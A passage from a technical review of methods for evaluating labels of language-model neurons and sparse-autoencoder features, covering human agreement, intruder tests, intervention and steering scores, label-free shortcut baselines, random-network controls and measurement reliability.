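Linear Explanations ranked first no matter how the researchers combined the ratings. They think this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole activation range. The language-model methods focus on the images with the strongest activations, which can make their labels too specific, and the quality of their labels varies more.

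The size of the lead is less certain. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to help choose its labels, so using SigLIP's estimates in the scoring could favour it. With the same β for every image, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant in either classifier (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). Members of the team had also worked on three of the five methods, including Linear Explanations, which made blinding the raters especially important.

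Even the best average, 0.21, is low. Some neurons scored much higher, including one above 0.5 that seems to fire only on ibexes and mountain goats. Others are polysemantic, like a neuron that fires on both trains and invertebrates. The researchers suggest that language-model methods might work better on SAE features, whose strongest examples are more representative.

### How well automated scores agree with people

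Paulo and colleagues compared human ratings with automated scores for 81 labels, using 700 texts in total. For each text, people chose one of four options: the label is unrelated to the text, is vaguely related to it, is incomplete but present in it, or describes the activation of the tokens. Each label's rating is an average over at least five texts. The rank correlations with the automated scores were:

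| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 labels, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.73 for simulation, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection may be due to chance. The gap between these three scores and the other two is more convincing.

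Fuzzing may also have an advantage because the highest rating concerns the activation of particular tokens, which is close to what a scorer judges in fuzzing. If people had read unmarked texts and predicted which ones activate the feature, their ratings might have agreed better with detection. If most of the texts activated the feature, the human ratings mainly reflect the label's recall.

### Finding the intruder without a label

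A low human rating can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no recognisable pattern. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses an intruder test that leaves out the label. A rater sees five excerpts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature and come from the same activation decile, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. The rater has to find the fifth, and a rater who guesses will be right 20% of the time.

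Several details prevent the format from revealing the answer. Active tokens are marked in the other excerpts, so the intruder has as many marks as those excerpts have on average, placed on random tokens. The rater doesn't know the decile. Consecutive questions usually concern different features because people would otherwise learn a feature's pattern from earlier questions, whereas a language model starts afresh each time.

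The authors took the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% in the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The preprint, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), had reported 65% on 56 features, so nearly doubling the sample hardly changed the average. Scores for single features are much less precise than the average because people answered only 10 to 20 questions about each.

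Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. This is higher than the agreement in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, but there the people and models did different tasks, while here they did the same one. Human intruder scores also had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing and 0.48 with detection. Fuzzing may again have done better because the human task again included marked tokens.

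In a variant of the test, all five excerpts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile. If a feature only detects whether something is present, its strong and weak examples should look alike, and accuracy should stay near 20%. When four excerpts came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. So for many features, weak examples look different from strong ones. In the reverse case, with one strong example among weak ones, accuracy fell to about 13%, below chance. Perhaps the strong example looked like the clearest case of the pattern, so the model picked one of the weak ones instead.

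Like Anthropic's contrastive test, the intruder test can help validate a label if the same raters also take a test that uses the label. A high intruder score doesn't show that raters understood the feature exactly, because the intruder is usually about something else. A rater can spot it among four "don't stop" sentences without noticing the "don't".

### When people are a sound standard

Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and accept language models as judges only if they agree with people. Using people as the standard makes sense only if they agree with one another. In the intruder test, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 across 40 features, although each feature had only three to five questions.

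*Beyond Top Activations* measures agreement among crowd workers with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Kappa was 0.19 for neurons in one classifier and 0.27 for neurons in the other. On a validation set with clearer concepts, crowd workers reached 0.40 and three of the paper's authors reached 0.77. Part of the difference is probably effort, since a worker spends about 15 seconds on 15 images. But some of the disagreement comes from the labels. MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity" as a label, and raters can't tell which images fit that. Low agreement on one label, among raters who agree on others, suggests that its wording is too vague to test.

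Whether human ratings are worth paying for also depends on the budget. In the validation study, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label. The researchers recommend using SigLIP alone if the budget covers fewer than 100 ratings per label, both SigLIP and people between 100 and 1,000, and people alone above that. These thresholds come from ten neurons with ordinary ImageNet categories such as animals, which SigLIP recognises well. For concepts it recognises badly, human ratings should become worthwhile at much smaller budgets.

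Expertise matters because raters can only judge distinctions they can see. Someone who reads neither Arabic nor Farsi can confirm that A/1/3450 fires on Arabic script, but can't tell whether a text is in the Arabic language. *Beyond Top Activations* warns that crowd workers may favour simple labels over accurate ones that require specialist knowledge. Agreement among raters doesn't protect against this, because raters who all lack the same knowledge can agree on a wrong answer.

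The hardest cases are features whose pattern has no name. Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that an interpretable feature's meaning must fit into a few words. They count a feature as interpretable if people can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, just as a reader can recognise a writer's style without being able to describe it. A feature with a high intruder score and no good label may have such a pattern. A low intruder score is harder to interpret, because the pattern may depend on more than 32 tokens of context or on knowledge that the raters lack.

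Language models might also find patterns that people can't see, and their scores would then overstate how understandable a feature is to people. Paulo and Belrose found little sign of this, since people mostly did better than Claude on the same features. They tested a small model's features with a language model from 2024, so the comparison would be worth repeating with stronger judges.

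## Intervention scoring, which tests the effect of changing a feature

Detection, simulation and human ratings all test a label against texts, so a good score is evidence only that a unit carries some information, such as whether a text mentions a year. To find out whether the model also uses that information, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and check whether the output changes as the label predicts.

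Labelling systems often leave out intervention scoring. The agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, for example, can run an intervention test on request, but by default it doesn't use the result to rank labels.

### Removing, steering and swapping

The usual interventions on an SAE feature all add some multiple of its decoder direction **d** to the model's state. If f is the feature's activation on the current token, the amounts are:

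| Intervention | Amount of **d** added | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, which sets the activation to zero | −f | Whether the model needs the feature on a text where it fires |
| Adding a fixed push | α | What the feature makes the model do |
| Clamping the activation at a value c | c − f | The same, with equal activation on every token |
| Swapping in the activation f′ from another text | f′ − f | Whether the feature carries a difference between the two texts |

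Steering means adding or clamping. Ablation changes nothing on texts where the feature is silent, whereas steering works on any text.

To clamp a feature, Templeton and colleagues split the model's state into the SAE's reconstruction and a remainder. They change the feature's activation in the reconstruction, add the remainder back, and run the later layers. Without the remainder, the SAE's errors would also affect the output.

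*Scaling Monosemanticity* steered a code-error feature in both directions. With the feature set to three times its maximum activation, the model responded to a correct program with an error message. With it set to minus five times the maximum, the model responded to a program containing the typo "rihgt" with the output the program would have produced without the bug. The label "errors in code" predicts both results, although the feature's activation is never naturally negative.

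Ablation can show which features matter for a particular answer. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany. The largest effects came from features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. When the question was about the main rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. A label can therefore describe a feature's role correctly on one prompt and not on another.

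Ablating every feature separately is slow, so the researchers also used a faster estimate called attribution. It multiplies a feature's activation by the rate at which the answer changes as the state moves along **d**. On two short prompts, attribution correlated with the effect of ablation at about 0.81, so it is a reasonable way to choose which features to ablate.

### Swapping one year for another

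Huang and colleagues illustrate their causal test with the prompt "The year after Y is". Suppose a neuron has the label "years", and the model always completes this prompt correctly. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
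3. Check the answer. If the model takes the year from this neuron, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the source prompt's answer. If M(s) is the model's answer to source prompt s, and M(b; a←a(s)) is its answer to base prompt b after the swap, the score over a set P of pairs is

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf 1\{M(b;\,a\leftarrow a(s))=M(s)\}$$

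IIA stands for interchange intervention accuracy.

The researchers wrote two tasks for each of six concepts that often appear in GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL. The tasks include converting miles to kilometres, naming a country's capital and putting a verb in the past tense. The researchers checked that GPT-2 XL could do each task and tested 256 random pairs of prompts.

They swapped neurons in groups. To form a group, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept and took the top K%, with K ranging from 1 to 100. For comparison, they also formed groups at random and by a simple correlation that favours neurons with high activations on examples of the concept and low activations on other tokens.

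On most tasks, using GPT-4's labels to choose which groups of neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. The labels did better than chance for numbers, but choosing by correlation worked far better on every concept. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

### Whether single neurons were a fair target

The comparison puts GPT-4's labels at some disadvantage, because the correlation method selects neurons using the test prompts, whereas GPT-4 wrote its labels from other texts. Some concepts are also too rare among the labels to fill a group. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, so the top 1% is 64 neurons. Labels about plurals make up only 0.1% of the total, or about six per layer if evenly spread, so the other 58 neurons in the group must have labels about something else. But 9% of labels concern verbs, and the groups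 for verbs still did no better than chance.

The swap also tests whether a neuron distinguishes between examples of a concept, which many labels don't imply. Both prompts in a pair contain an example of the concept, so a neuron that fires equally on every year has the same activation in both, and swapping it changes nothing. The neuron would fail the test even though the label "years" describes it accurately. A fairer test for such a neuron would take the activation from a prompt without a year and check whether the model stops answering with a year.

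This objection doesn't fully explain the result, because the correlation method also looks for neurons that fire on the concept in general, and intervening on the groups it found changed many answers. GPT-4's labels evidently missed many of the neurons that affected the answers.

Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. They think the important structure is probably spread over many neurons. If so, swapping one neuron would fail even if its label were perfect. The results don't contradict OpenAI, which claimed only that its best labels account for strong activations. But anyone who edits a model on the basis of such labels is assuming that changing a neuron has the effect its label predicts, and the results refute that assumption.

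### Comparing steered text with clean text

Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring for SAE features, where there may be no task with a correct answer. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer, here a small Llama model, reads each passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The researchers then record the probability that the scorer gives to the label z as the next words. The score is the average increase in log probability over prompts x:

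$$S=\mathbb E_x\big[\log p(z\mid\text{steered text})-\log p(z\mid\text{clean text})\big]$$

If the label "reputation" has a probability of 1 in 2,000 after the clean text and 1 in 100 after the steered text, the prompt contributes log 20, or about 3, to the score. Short, common labels are more probable after any text, and subtracting the label's log probability after the clean text removes most of that advantage.

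The test uses 30 prompts per feature, each ending at the first token where the feature fires. The model then generates up to eight more tokens. An explainer writes the feature's label from ten other prompts, using the tokens whose probability rose most when the feature was amplified, so the label describes the feature's effect rather than the texts that activate it.

A strong enough push makes almost any direction easy to describe. If the model repeats "school" after every prompt, the label "school" will score well even if the direction is arbitrary. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. They measure this amount by the KL divergence between the normal probabilities p and the steered ones p′ for each possible next token t:

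$$\sigma=\mathbb E_x\left[\sum_t p(t\mid x)\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p'(t\mid x)}\right]$$

For example, an intervention that changes the probabilities of two equally likely tokens to 80% and 20% has a strength of 0.22. The same α may change the output greatly for one feature and barely for another, so the researchers adjust α for each feature until σ is within about 10% of a target.

The experiment on Gemma 2 9b had two controls. One used an SAE with 131,072 random directions, and the other shuffled the labels among real features. Real features with their own labels scored higher than both. The higher score than with shuffled labels makes it unlikely that the scorer finds any label more plausible after strange text, and the higher score than with random directions makes it unlikely that any direction would do equally well. The advantage over random directions was greater for stronger interventions.

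At layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Each feature had two labels. Fuzzing tested one written from activating texts, and intervention scoring tested one written from the feature's effects. The correlation therefore suggests only that features whose inputs are hard to describe sometimes have effects that are easy to describe. It doesn't mean that labels accurate about inputs tend to be wrong about effects. In the early layers, where all the intervention scores were small, there was little correlation.

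One feature at layer 32 makes the model write words associated with reputation. The word "reputation" is enough to describe this effect, but no simple description fits the feature's inputs, and its detection score is only 0.6. The feature fires where words about reputation are likely to come next, which can happen in texts on any subject. A label that covered all these places would have to summarise how the model predicts those words.

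### Labels written from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared ordinary labels, based on activating texts, with two kinds based on outputs. VocabProj, which needs no text, uses the model's final layer to convert the feature's direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and an explainer summarises the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random excerpts, and the explainer summarises the tokens whose scores changed most.

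To test a label's claim about outputs, they steered the model with the labelled feature and with two random ones, again matching the strength by KL divergence. A language model read the label and the three sets of generated texts, and chose the set that matched. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For Gemma 2 features in the main stream of activations between layers, the judge was right this often:

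| Source of the label | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 49.2% |
| VocabProj | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 54.9% |

Labels from activating texts therefore contain some information about effects, but less than labels based on outputs. The ranking reversed when the researchers tested whether sentences written from the label activated the unit more than neutral sentences did. For neurons in a Llama model, labels from activating texts passed this test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. Combining the sources gave the best results overall, and for Gemma 2 the combinations improved on the best single source by 6% to 10% on both tests.

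The researchers also read the ordinary and VocabProj labels for 100 features where both labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For another 23, one label was broader than the other, and for 23 more, they described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature has the input label "political events and milestones" and an output label about days, weeks and months. The labels of the remaining 13 had no clear connection.

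Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature but are missing from the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, built from the feature's output labels and tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the main stream, but only 9.1% of those in the MLP blocks, where a model's neurons are. This test was lenient, since a feature had to fire on only one prompt. Most successful prompts contained only one ordinary token. The main limitation of both output methods is that they describe effects through individual tokens, so they suit a feature that promotes words about war better than one that tracks position in a text.

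### Which features steer well

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which activate on a recognisable kind of token, from output features, which make the model produce such a token. They compute both scores from a list of the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and measure how much the probability of the best-ranked token on the list increases, with a small adjustment for its rank.

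In Gemma 2, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in the layers between had low scores on both. A label written from activating texts is therefore least likely to predict the effects of changing a feature in the late layers, where those effects are easiest to see.

Choosing features by output score improves steering. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, rates text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, then combines the ratings. These are the averages for Gemma 2 9b:

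| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement the paper reports is relative to AxBench's original figures. When the researchers repeated the test themselves, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the filter, while the other methods were scored on every concept.

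A good label score is only weak evidence that a feature will steer well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared the average detection scores of 90 SAEs with how well their features steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher detection score steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among those with many active features.

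The same paper then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.52% compared with selection by output score, although part of the gain may come from keeping whichever group of features steered best for each SAE. Among the selected features, the correlation with detection scores fell to about zero. The selection rule can find features with large effects, but it can't validate their labels because it doesn't measure what those effects mean.

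*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features whose activations best track a behaviour are not necessarily the best for steering it. Steering worked about equally well with features that point in nearly the same direction as a classifier trained to detect the behaviour. This suggests that several features may share one concept.

Features that share a concept can also make a successful intervention harder to interpret. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest push that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions lay close to many others generally needed a smaller push, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9b. This is probably because a push of α along one direction also moves the state by αc along another, where c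 is their cosine similarity. If c is 0.4, a push of 5 moves the state by 2 along the neighbour's direction. So the model may refuse more because of the neighbouring features, even if the steered feature's label is wrong.

### Steering beyond the natural range

In a well-known steering experiment, Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation on every token. According to Anthropic, the steered model described itself as the bridge. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge in the fog. Anthropic put the model online for a day in May 2024.

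This is good evidence that later layers use the feature's direction as a representation of the bridge. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary activations, which are at least ten times smaller, because effects in a deep model need not be proportional to the size of the activation.

One reason is that most language models rescale their state to a standard length before each layer reads it. Suppose the state has length 1 and is perpendicular to **d**. After a push of α and rescaling, the components along **d** and along the original state are

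$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

With α at 0.5, the feature's component is 0.45 and that of everything else the model was representing is 0.89. With α at 5, they are 0.98 and 0.20. Making the push ten times as strong only about doubles the feature's component, but it reduces everything else to less than a quarter of its previous size. An extreme push therefore shows what the model does when little except the bridge remains. Templeton and colleagues found that at about 100 times the maximum, models typically produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

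They also found that setting a feature to a value within its natural range usually had no interesting effect. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while related features normally fire together. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the most active features include ones for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases with "Golden Gate", names of specific bridges and famous landmarks. Pushing one feature to ten times its maximum may imitate the effect of the whole group. If so, the label describes the group's effect, and the single feature's ordinary contribution could be small.

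*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, not only extreme steering, often produce internal states unlike any that occur naturally. Some of these states are harmless, but others can make the model behave in ways that reveal little about how it normally works.

A researcher could test ordinary activations by setting the bridge feature to zero on texts where it fires moderately and checking whether words about the bridge become less likely. Zero is the feature's most common value, so this is a milder change than a tenfold increase, though removing only this feature from a text about the bridge may still create an unusual combination of activations. The researcher could also clamp the feature at a quarter, a half and all of its maximum, both alone and together with the features that normally accompany it.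 If the effect grows steadily from the small values, it is much safer to extrapolate from strong steering to ordinary activations.

### What a failed intervention refutes

An intervention can fail even when the feature matters, for example because the push is too weak. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9b, Khan and colleagues tested 100 features. For 46 of them, no push raised refusals by the required amount, but a strong push in the opposite direction did reduce refusals. If the push keeps getting stronger, the text eventually breaks down. At layer 20, they had to discard about 24% of their results as degenerate. The measurement can also miss an effect. Their keyword search detected only 57.5% of refusals, so some features may have passed the threshold unnoticed.

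Ablating a feature that the model uses can also have no effect, because another feature acts as a backup. Suppose a later feature fires whenever its total input is above 1, and two earlier features each contribute 1.5. Removing either one leaves 1.5, so the later feature still fires. Only removing both shows that the model uses them. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore try ablating similar features together.

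If the effect is still absent after these checks, the label's claim about behaviour is false for the prompts and strengths tested. Its claim about inputs depends on separate evidence. For example, the "primary" feature that Arad and colleagues describe still fires reliably on that word. Successful steering also doesn't support a label's claim about inputs if the label fits few of the texts on which the feature fires.

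| Label fits the inputs | Label fits the effect | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Fires on X and promotes X" |
| Yes | No | "Fires on X", with a separate label for the effect if there is one |
| No | Yes | "Promotes X", with a separate label for the inputs if there is one |
| No | No | Withdraw the label |

For the feature that connects business competition with war, the label becomes "fires on business competition and promotes words about war". Someone who only wants to detect discussions of competition can rely on the first half even if steering fails, but changing what the model writes requires evidence for the second half.

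## What a high score proves, given controls and repeat measurements

Suppose a label scores 0.84 on fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5. The score is evidence for the label only if a wrong label would have scored lower on the same texts, and it is of little use if another sample of texts would give a very different score. Recent studies have tested both conditions and found problems in several widely used pipelines.

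### Passing the test without the label

Chen's October 2026 paper examines 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The language models that scored the labels averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked scored 0.979. This explanation-free rule depends only on how the tester built the items and ignores the label and the words of the text.

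The rule works because Neuronpedia's program centres each 17-token active window on the strongest activation, which falls on the centre token in 91.3% of cases. The program then marks every token with at least 30% of the window's highest activation, so the centre is nearly always marked. For inactive windows, it picks the positions to mark with a random-number generator that restarts from the same seed each time, so the marks keep landing in the same places, which almost never include the centre.

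The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the version of the code that Neuronpedia probably used. If that guess is wrong, only the positions of the marks in inactive windows change. These windows average 3.6 marks, so randomly placed marks would hit the centre about 21% of the time, and the centre rule would score 0.880. It would then beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. A rule based on the number of marks is safer evidence because the number doesn't depend on the guess. Active windows average only 1.9 marks, and this rule scores 0.969.

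Other pipelines have different cues. EleutherAI's current code always marks the same position in inactive windows, and a rule that rejects any window with a mark there scores 0.978. SAEBench shows its windows without marks, which rules out this kind of shortcut. EleutherAI's code also reuses a random seed, so the explainer has already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test texts.

A successful rule doesn't show that the language models used the same cue, and Chen found no sign that they used the centre mark. In the runs for 50 features, each of three scorers judged 16 windows where following the centre mark would have given the wrong answer. Each accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active windows with an unmarked centre and rejected all five inactive windows with a marked one. It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the counting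 rule did well, but features that fire on one obvious token might be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

When Paulo and colleagues gave their scorer random labels, its median fuzzing score was 0.51, so the marks alone didn't help it much on their texts. Neuronpedia's 0.838 may also come mostly from the labels, but the score alone isn't enough to tell, because a rule that doesn't use the labels can reach it too.

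There is a limit to how well a rule based only on marks can do:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12(1+\text{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if active and inactive windows have the same distribution of marks and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Suppose 80% of active windows have one mark and 20% have two, and the reverse is true of inactive windows. The distance is 0.6, and no counting rule can score above 0.8. Chen proposes giving each inactive window the mark positions of a randomly chosen active one, though nobody has yet built a test this way. This would reduce the distance to zero and the expected score of any counting rule to 0.5.

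### Credit for recognising the right texts

Simulation scoring has a similar weakness, because its test set usually mixes top-activating texts with random ones. Here is an invented example with four sequences of four tokens:

| Sequence | True activations | Prediction of a rule without a label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
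| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The rule identifies which sequences contain an activation, but not which tokens it occurs on. The true activations have a mean of 0.875 and the predictions a mean of 0.5. The numerator of the correlation is 7, and the sums of squares are 87.75 and 4, so the correlation is 7/√(87.75 × 4), or about 0.37. Even predicting each sequence's true average (2, 1.5, 0 and 0) would raise it only to 0.38.

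For 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the neuron's five top-activating sequences and 0 for every token in the random ones. This rule gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 with the labels. The rule relies on OpenAI's files listing the top-activating sequences first. GPT-4 didn't see that order, so it couldn't have used the rule. But a label that conveys only a neuron's general topic could raise the score in the same way, since GPT-4 would predict higher activations throughout the texts on that topic.

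To separate this credit from skill at finding the right tokens, researchers can split the correlation into two parts:

$$r=r_w\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)}+r_b\sqrt{v\hat v}$$

Here v is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between sequences, and v̂ is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between the true and predicted sequence averages is r_b, and r_w is the correlation that remains after subtracting each sequence's average. In the invented example, the predictions never vary within a sequence, so v̂ is 1 and the within-sequence part of the score is zero. The score is therefore just the between-sequence part, 0.98 × √0.145, or about 0.37.

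The split can change how we read a comparison. Chen also ran the 400 neurons through Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. Jev averaged 0.197, a lead of 0.037 over GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead comes from differences between sequences and only 0.010 from those within them. So Jev was mainly better at judging which texts activate a neuron, and only slightly better at finding the activating tokens within a text.

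### Shuffled labels

The most direct way to check whether a label matters is to replace it with another feature's label and score the same texts again. For this control, Chen cut new 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random position, for 49 features. These are the average correlations:

| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev with the feature's own label | 0.331 |
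| Jev with a shuffled label | 0.013 |
| Best single position, the same for all features | 0.015 |
| True average activation of each window | 0.166 |

The labels affect the scores. Jev did better with the real label for 46 of the 49 features, and 0.285 of its 0.331 comes from differences within windows. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's own windows for the same features. The drop to 0.331 isn't necessarily due to the cropping, because the windows also differ in length and in their share of inactive texts. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen did not find that the cue changed which features scored best. The more immediate problem is that, on windows cropped around the activation, always predicting the centre token gives a correlation of about 0.73, far above Jev's score.

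Shortcuts are a bigger risk when researchers train a scorer on such windows. Chen trained a small model on them to predict which tokens a feature fires on, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, which is 83% of that. On the randomly cut text, the model trained with labels scored only 0.193. Anyone who fine-tunes a simulator should also train one without labels and compare the two.

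A large gap between real and shuffled labels proves little about precision. The shuffled label is usually about an unrelated topic, so almost any label on the right topic will score higher. For EleutherAI's "don't stop" feature, the overly broad label "the word 'stop'" would beat a shuffled one. A stricter control would use the label of a similar feature, or a simpler version of the label being tested. If "the word 'stop'" scores as high as "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", the test hasn't shown that the extra words are needed.

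### Features of networks that never learned anything

A label can pass all of these controls even if its feature has nothing to do with what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. The researchers then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

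In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the gap was wider in the smallest. The researchers also tested a trained model whose token embeddings they replaced with fresh noise at every occurrence, so the same word never had the same vector twice. Its labels scored close to chance. The method can therefore give near-chance scores when the input has no consistent structure, but random weights alone aren't enough to lower scores that far.

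Part of the reason may be that a random layer preserves much of the structure in its input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, **x** = D**z**, where **z** is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives W**x** = (WD)**z**. This changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of **z** active, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which this example leaves out. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks may also make their input look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

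The features do differ in how many kinds of token they respond to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If p_t is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise this way, so many of their features probably respond to one or a few tokens.

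Researchers disagree about what this means for SAEs. Some compared the result to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent activity in a dead salmon. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter replies that single-token features are the easiest to label, which could explain the similar scores. The commenter adds that all three sample features from a random network in the paper's appendix are single-token features. The thread also quotes Bricken and colleagues, who tried random weights in their one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token features but couldn't make much sense of the others. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* concludes that the result mainly shows that automated labelling is still poor.

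If a feature of a random network fires only on "span", then the label "the token 'span'" is correct and should score well, but that score doesn't show that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues similarly claim only that high average scores don't establish that SAEs have found learned computation, not that SAEs on trained models fail to find it. This limitation is a serious problem for anyone who ranks SAEs by their average label score, but a smaller one for someone who wants to know when a particular feature fires.

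The single-token explanation needs a stronger test than three examples, such as comparing trained and random networks using only features with similar entropy. If the scores still match among features that respond to many different tokens, easy single-token labels can't fully explain the match.

### Features with random directions

Another control keeps the trained network but restricts the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines that hold either the features' directions or their activation patterns to random values. The results were close to those of fully trained SAEs:

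| Test | Random baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing (predicting a property of the text from a few features) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE can get a high score of 0.87 without having learned its directions. Similarly, Bolukbasi and colleagues found much earlier that arbitrary directions in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons. The last row shows that intervention tests can have the same problem. But Paulo and colleagues found that real features had higher intervention scores than random directions, so the outcome depends on the test and the construction of the baseline.

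Some metrics pass controls like these. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared image features with human-annotated concepts. Scores based on matching features to these concepts dropped sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations. But the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on CKNNA, which measures whether two representations place the same items close together. Researchers should test a metric on such baselines before using it to choose between SAEs.

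### Whether a second measurement agrees

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The between-feature variance measures how much features differ in their long-run average scores, and the within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes between measurements. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the ICC is 0.5. If the within-feature standard deviation is 0.2 instead, the ICC falls to 0.2. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor and values above 0.75 as good. An estimate can be slightly negative when a feature's repeated scores differ as much as the scores of different features.

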